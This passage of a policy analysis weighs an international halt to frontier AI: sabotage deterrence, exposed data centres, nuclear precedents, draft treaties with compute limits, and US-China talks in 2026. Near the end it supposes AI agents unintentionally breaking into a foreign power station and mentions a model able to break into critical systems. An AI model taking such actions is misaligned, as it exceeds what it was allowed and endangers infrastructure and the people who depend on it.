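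MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, because developers save copies of a model during training and can return to an earlier one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. A rival might have to threaten much wider attacks to deter a determined country, and such attacks would be more likely to start a war.

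Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), raise another problem. If a rival threatens to destroy a country's programme, the country has little reason to stop, because stopping would have roughly the same result.

The victim of sabotage could also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide that sabotage was too dangerous, and the United States might expect it to.

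Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise limit. The United States has never said exactly how large a cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. Even unsuccessful threats could force a country to spend money protecting its data centres or to choose less dangerous methods. They also argue that the risk of attack comes from the race itself, so a planned system of warnings and inspections would reduce it.

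The power grid is a weak comparison, because everyone would know if an attack had shut it down, whereas AI research becomes automated gradually. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the building of large clusters, which rivals can observe. A halt with a compute threshold would do something similar. Either limit would make it clearer when a country had broken the rules, but would not make sabotage more effective.

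Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates how likely these threats are to matter. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The inputs are his own guesses, but at those odds a government could take the threat seriously without relying on it to hold back a rival.

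### Data centres that rivals could destroy

A treaty could make the threat of force easier to carry out. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that countries build large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with many missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want countries to agree not to harden the data centres against attack. Carlsmith suggests that members of an agreement could put approved data centres where others could strike them if cooperation broke down. If one government expelled the inspectors, the others could then attack its data centres without waiting for sanctions to work.

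A country would find it hard to protect its data centres from attack secretly. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre deep underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, so rivals might notice and attack before it was finished. Moving existing data centres would also take years. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue account for 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, so an attack on most of a large country's compute would have to hit dozens of places and could hardly look limited. Gathering the permitted chips in a few declared data centres would reduce the number of targets.

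Delaney lists weaker computer security as an option for governments that want mutual threats to work, because rivals could then see what a project was doing and disable it without missiles. But thieves could use the same weaknesses to copy a model's weights. Remote sites pose a similar but milder problem, because a government might be more willing to order an attack that it expected to kill few people.

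Carlsmith considers mutual sabotage "dangerously unstable", partly because one side might develop a defence and could then break out safely while its rival's data centres were still exposed.

### What happened to suspected nuclear programmes

Governments have tried most of these responses against countries that they suspected of developing nuclear weapons.

| Country | What others did | What happened |
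|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | American pressure | It ended its programme in 1988 |
| Iraq | Israeli air strike in 1981; sanctions, war and inspections from 1990 | A secret programme grew after the strike; inspectors dismantled it in the 1990s |
| Libya | Sanctions and secret talks | It gave up its programme in 2003 |
| North Korea | Talks; UN sanctions from 2006 | It tested a bomb in 2006 and now has dozens of warheads |
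| Iran | Sabotage, sanctions and the 2015 deal; air strikes in 2025 | It kept to the deal until after the United States left, then enriched uranium far beyond the limits |

Taiwan was the easiest to stop because it depended on American protection and a senior scientist in its nuclear programme had been informing the CIA. North Korea was in a much stronger position because it could shell Seoul and China did not want the North Korean government to collapse. North Korea expelled inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested its first bomb almost four years later, so other countries had plenty of time to respond but did not stop it.

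Force also had mixed results. Many historians think Israel's strike on Iraq's reactor made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb and drove the work into hiding. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq because of weapons programmes that no longer existed. A government that bombed a data centre could make the same mistake, because it is harder to tell what chips are computing than whether a country has centrifuges. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, international inspectors could not check what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

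How earlier deals turned out also affects whether the next country will agree. NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, eight years after he gave up his nuclear programme, and North Korean officials cited this as a reason to keep their weapons. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. A government asked to give up advanced AI would want some assurance that its rivals would keep their promises once it was weaker.

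No country in the table had a usable nuclear weapon when others attacked it. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Both countries now have nuclear weapons and lead the world in AI, so the cases where force seemed possible offer little evidence about a breakout by either of them.

### The danger of war

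A halt may need some threat of force. In a 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that countries in an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Barnett thinks leaders might be unwilling to promise such an attack, but he expects that those worried enough to stop their own AI development would also be worried enough to enforce the rules.

Rendall and colleagues compare the possible stakes to those of the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a shift in the balance of power. They point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each expect to win. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already damaged its systems.

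The threat of sabotage is supposed to prevent such a crisis, but it works only if both sides understand it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that, as with nuclear weapons, one side may be unaware of the threat. It also predicts that any balance based on sabotage would be temporary because chips and algorithms keep improving.

Two proposals from RAND rely less on stopping the other side. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt, so that a rival's lead or attack would matter less. Such resilience might make a race less dangerous, but hardened data centres would make a halt harder to enforce.

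### Who would control the enforcers

Even if the enforcers avoided war with each other, a body strong enough to enforce a halt everywhere could abuse its power. Carlsmith counts this among his main worries about a halt, because such a body would need enough power to overcome the commercial and military ambitions of the most powerful countries.

A country or coalition that enforced a halt might also have the most capable AI, and could use it to build the military advantage that enforcement depended on. Carlsmith is wary of this even if the coalition is democratic. He considers the problem smaller within one country, where a national AI regulator could stop a training run without owning a model, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft without building any. No neutral authority of this kind exists above the great powers.

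Countries may refuse to join an agreement they consider unfair. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament, and forbids every other member from having them. India refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory, and later built its own weapons. Other countries could make the same complaint about an AI agreement that left the United States and China with most of the world's chips and the strongest permitted models.

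Unrestricted development could also concentrate power in the first company or government to build superintelligence. A halt might give countries time to prepare laws and institutions that would prevent this. Carlsmith is therefore unsure whether a halt would make concentrated power more or less likely, and thinks it depends on how the halt is designed.

He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring them to publish what they do, and having their powers expire on a set date unless members renew them. But several bodies that must agree will act more slowly, perhaps too slowly for a breakout lasting four months. A patient violator would also know from the expiry date when the inspections might end.

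## Draft agreements and the state of talks between governments

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several agreements that would stop or limit AI development, but they disagree about who should run such an agreement and when it should end. Governments have committed to much less. The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI's risks and to tell each other about dangerous incidents, but neither supports a halt.

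### Six drafts

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty text with a commentary on its articles. Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and a fourth colleague, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote it.

Three more drafts limit the size of training runs. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* combines its cap with licences for weaker systems. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, would ban superintelligence for 20 years while countries set up institutions to oversee AI. *Building the Pause Button* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, would combine limits built into chips with chip tracking, export controls and caps on production.

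Two plans from 2026 rely less on a fixed number. The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July. In October, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published the hardwired pause, which would change the chips factories make.

| Draft | What it would stop | Training limit | Who must join | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | 10²⁴ FLOP | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, perhaps after decades |
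| *Building the Pause Button* | Large training runs | 10²⁵ FLOP | Countries worldwide | No fixed date |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence | 10²⁷ FLOP | Countries worldwide | After 20 years |
| Keep the Future Human | Training and running models above two caps | 10²⁷ FLOP | The United States and China first | No fixed date |
| Hardwired pause | Production of chips that can train frontier models | Acts through chip design | The United States and China, preferably others | After about ten years |
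| Plan A | A race from 2029; all frontier development from 2035 | Depends on capability | The United States and China | Development restarts in 2040 |

All six need the two leading countries, the United States and China, to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

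### The strictest treaty

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so their proposed rules limit training compute instead. Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need approval and could use only methods on an official list. Smaller runs would not need approval.

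The treaty would set a tighter limit of 10²³ FLOP on any further training of existing models. Their developers have already done the compute-intensive pretraining, so a little more compute could make the models much more capable. The treaty would also treat anyone who broke the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to argue about what the developer intended.

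The United States and China would run the agreement through a two-member council, which other powerful states might join later. The council could take new measures only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical staff. This arrangement reflects where most of the chips and frontier companies are, and it gives both governments less to fear from signing. But challenge inspections would also need the council's approval, so on a plain reading, either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The agreement partly makes up for this by protecting each country's right to gather its own intelligence.

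Smaller countries would have little say but strong reasons to join. Only members could own or operate AI chips or chip factories that might lead to superintelligence. Members would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop non-members. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires less of its members, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all obtained nuclear weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues think the world could not survive one comparable failure with superintelligence.

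They cite the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent, since it dealt with a weapon before armies had come to depend on it. The precedent is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because the protocol forbids countries to use or transfer such lasers but not to develop or test them.

The halt would end only after years of successful research on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Scher and colleagues also suggest waiting for strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project that could proceed cautiously. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. A government that suspected a rival of running a secret project might cancel the agreement early and build superintelligence itself.

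### Why the treaty starts at 16 chips

Inspectors would monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. At a nominal 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 16 chips would need 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone could still attempt this on a smaller cluster, but it would take so long that the treaty would leave such clusters without monitoring.

The same two-year standard gives very different inspection jobs for the other limits, assuming 1 MW per 1,000 chips:

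| Training limit | H100s that could reach it in two years | Power they would draw |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 | 16 kilowatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 160 | 160 kilowatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 16,000 | 16 MW |

Satellites might find a site with 16,000 H100s. With a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵, inspectors would depend on registers, sales records and informants.

Scher and colleagues also wanted to avoid monitoring ordinary people. Their limit for unmonitored clusters was 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Two servers with eight H100s each would be just within the limit, and a third in the same building would bring all of them under monitoring. Chips in different places would count as one cluster if they worked on a task together or had links faster than 25 gigabits a second, which home internet connections don't reach.

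The treaty would count every low-precision operation, and chips perform these faster, so 16 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about one year rather than two. Even at the nominal speed, they could pass the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training of existing models in 72 days. The 16-chip rule therefore protects much better against new models than against forbidden changes to existing ones.

### Why the limits differ a thousandfold

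Nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, so Scher and colleagues propose a low limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Some strong 2025 models took more than that to train, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). They expect better algorithms to make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable by the time a treaty began, possibly much more so.

Aguirre's cap is 1,000 times higher because he aims it mainly at superintelligence. But by Kaplan's figures, a 10²⁷ limit would have allowed Anthropic to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

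If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer restricted to 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 6.3 years to match what a developer with 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times as much, could do today. Scher and colleagues would lengthen this time by restricting research. They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but argue that without them ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they would not want governments to monitor those computers.

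A lower limit gives up more useful AI and brings universities and small companies, as well as the largest ones, into the monitoring system. The 10²⁵ limit in *Building the Pause Button* is a compromise that matches the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Someone who doubts that inspectors could find a 160-chip cluster has a practical reason to prefer 10²⁷, even if a lower limit would be safer in theory.

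All the limits in the 2025 treaty text may have come too late, because Scher and colleagues wanted to halt development before anyone built AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for such research, so a treaty signed now might need much more monitoring of inference than the 2025 text provides.

### A pause built into the chips

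Under the hardwired pause, chip factories would switch to inference-only chips, which lack operations needed for efficient training. Some of these chips could have the design and weights of one approved model built permanently into their circuits.

Such model-specific chips already exist. They have not sold widely because companies replace their best models so often that a chip tied to one model soon becomes obsolete. Mint's article on the plan points out that a pause would remove this problem. The companies whose models went into the chips could then become privileged monopolists, so the plan would need rules to stop them from exploiting customers.

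The change would take years, and in the meantime governments would have to find and monitor the old chips. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who helped write the plan, thinks most of these chips have left long paper trails. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, he notes that an American business with $10 million of new computers has a strong reason to report them, since it would otherwise lose the tax deduction. Tax records would be much less useful for finding a government's own secret data centre.

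Fithian is confident mainly because the violation he has in mind is very large. He says OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. At their nominal speed, 100,000 H100s would perform more than 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. The run he is worried about is therefore a thousand times larger than the one Scher and colleagues want to catch, so both can be right about how hard their own target would be to hide.

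He also says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. That may be true, but China already has enough chips for such a run, and the hard part would be hiding it.

The plan allows research in what Mint calls scientific preserves. Countries would govern these sites jointly and keep some chips capable of training AI models there for declared, transparent work. This partly answers Carlsmith's objection that a complete stop would halt safety research too, but someone would still have to decide which projects to admit.

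The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause and need only proof that the other is doing so. Fithian's co-author Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, told Nautilus that political willingness was possibly the hardest part. He thought an American pause might encourage China to consider one, but that the full ten-year pause would need both countries.

### Plan A's later pause

Plan A would let AI become much more capable before halting its development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that the group was "not exactly de-growthers" but that people would have to avoid AI's risks to enjoy its benefits.

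In the plan Gan describes, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Development continues until 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and then stops for five years. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Researchers also make their work transparent.

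This timetable would give countries six years of cooperation to develop inspection technology before the pause depended on it, and they could benefit from more capable AI in the meantime.

Plan A is risky because countries would enter the pause with models able to do expert AI research, leaving less time to respond to a breakout than under Scher and colleagues' treaty. It also needs an agreement by 2029, and some members of the AI Futures Project think aggressive slowing should probably start before then.

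### What the companies' employees asked for

AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and eventually more than 1,300. The signatories warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

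That is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi thinks this distinction helped attract so many signatories, because people could sign without believing it was time to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* reports that signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added a note that the idea "works only if it is done internationally" and that a bad version could make things worse.

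In September Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and the leaders of several other companies supported him. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the risks and said that American law already banned dangerous technologies. He wanted the United States to keep improving its AI to stay ahead of China. The Israeli news site ynet reports that David Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking anyone's permission if they really wanted to.

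The same article quotes Global Times, a newspaper close to the Chinese government, which called Amodei's plan a Cold War tactic and said his real aim was to hold back Chinese technology and keep China from helping to write the world's rules. Amodei had given it some grounds for suspicion by proposing that democracies set safety standards together and then find ways to make Chinese developers comply.

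### From Woodside to Washington

The United States and China first discussed AI's dangers at a high level in Woodside, California, in 2023, and in 2024 they sent delegations to Switzerland. Four people who attended the Swiss meeting told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

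Even so, in November 2024 the two countries agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Neither government had to give up much, since neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Sullivan said he had urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but the administration showed little interest until the spring of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model, which could break into important computer systems, then alarmed officials in both capitals, and they began to discuss an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May.

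Scientists from both countries have gone further. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, called for a rule that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Neither government has adopted that rule.

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese foreign ministry continued to call it AI.

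The US and China have agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence and an incident channel, but the White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, immediately wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Most draft agreements for a halt would need at least some global governance.

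Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on when to inform each other. He suggested that an AI system breaking into computers in the other country might be one trigger.

Such a message could keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack if, for example, an American company's AI agents unintentionally broke into a Chinese power station. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an incident was not an attack. The channel would help in that case, but it would not let anyone check whether a country had stopped training.

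### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In an interview afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported a more general statement from Xi, that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

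Neither side announced anything that would restrict training. Bessent had said before the meeting that he expected the countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would help with a later agreement on safe development, since the two countries would have to agree on tests before they could agree on which models passed.

Chips remained a source of conflict. The American rule on rented computing had come out three days earlier, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to it, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent confirmed that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

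Presidents Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A new trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks soon after the truce ends.

### Whether the talks could lead to more

Most analysts expect little more from these talks for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him freer to approve discussions. But Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe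 it can catch up. In models of an AI race, restraint is also hardest when rivals are nearly equal.

Forecasts about these governments have gone out of date quickly, though. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI policy centre in Washington, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. Four months later the White House announced a formal dialogue. Mehta was describing the situation at the time, and a dialogue is much easier to accept than a halt. But one alarming model was enough to persuade the administration to talk, and a worse incident might persuade it to go further.

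AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that countries can slow AI development without waiting for better verification technology. Under its proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies, with access to offices, messages, code and records of computer use. They could then check whether companies follow detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

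Governments could start this form of inspection sooner than they could redesign millions of chips. But it would expose more secrets than almost any other form, and it would cover only known companies.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that governments should give up on stopping AI and instead control its most dangerous uses. One of its examples is the June order against Anthropic, which did nothing about rival models that could find the same software flaws. The article concedes that if nobody can verify what a rival's AI can do, it is unclear why any other promise would hold. The Peru agreement has that weakness, because an outsider can't see what software a nuclear command system uses.

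In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress and their colleagues recommend preparing for a slowdown without committing to one. They find good evidence that AI research is becoming automated but less evidence that this will cause severe risks, and they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing AI development would outweigh the drawbacks. They still want governments to develop verification technology and keep diplomatic options open, because a slowdown would be impossible to arrange at short notice without them.

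They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, which would give it more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. But when American officials wanted to discuss runaway AI in Switzerland, Chinese officials raised the measures that extend that lead, such as chip controls. Washington may therefore have to decide how much of its advantage in chips it would trade for a Chinese promise to stop, and so far it has refused to negotiate over that advantage.
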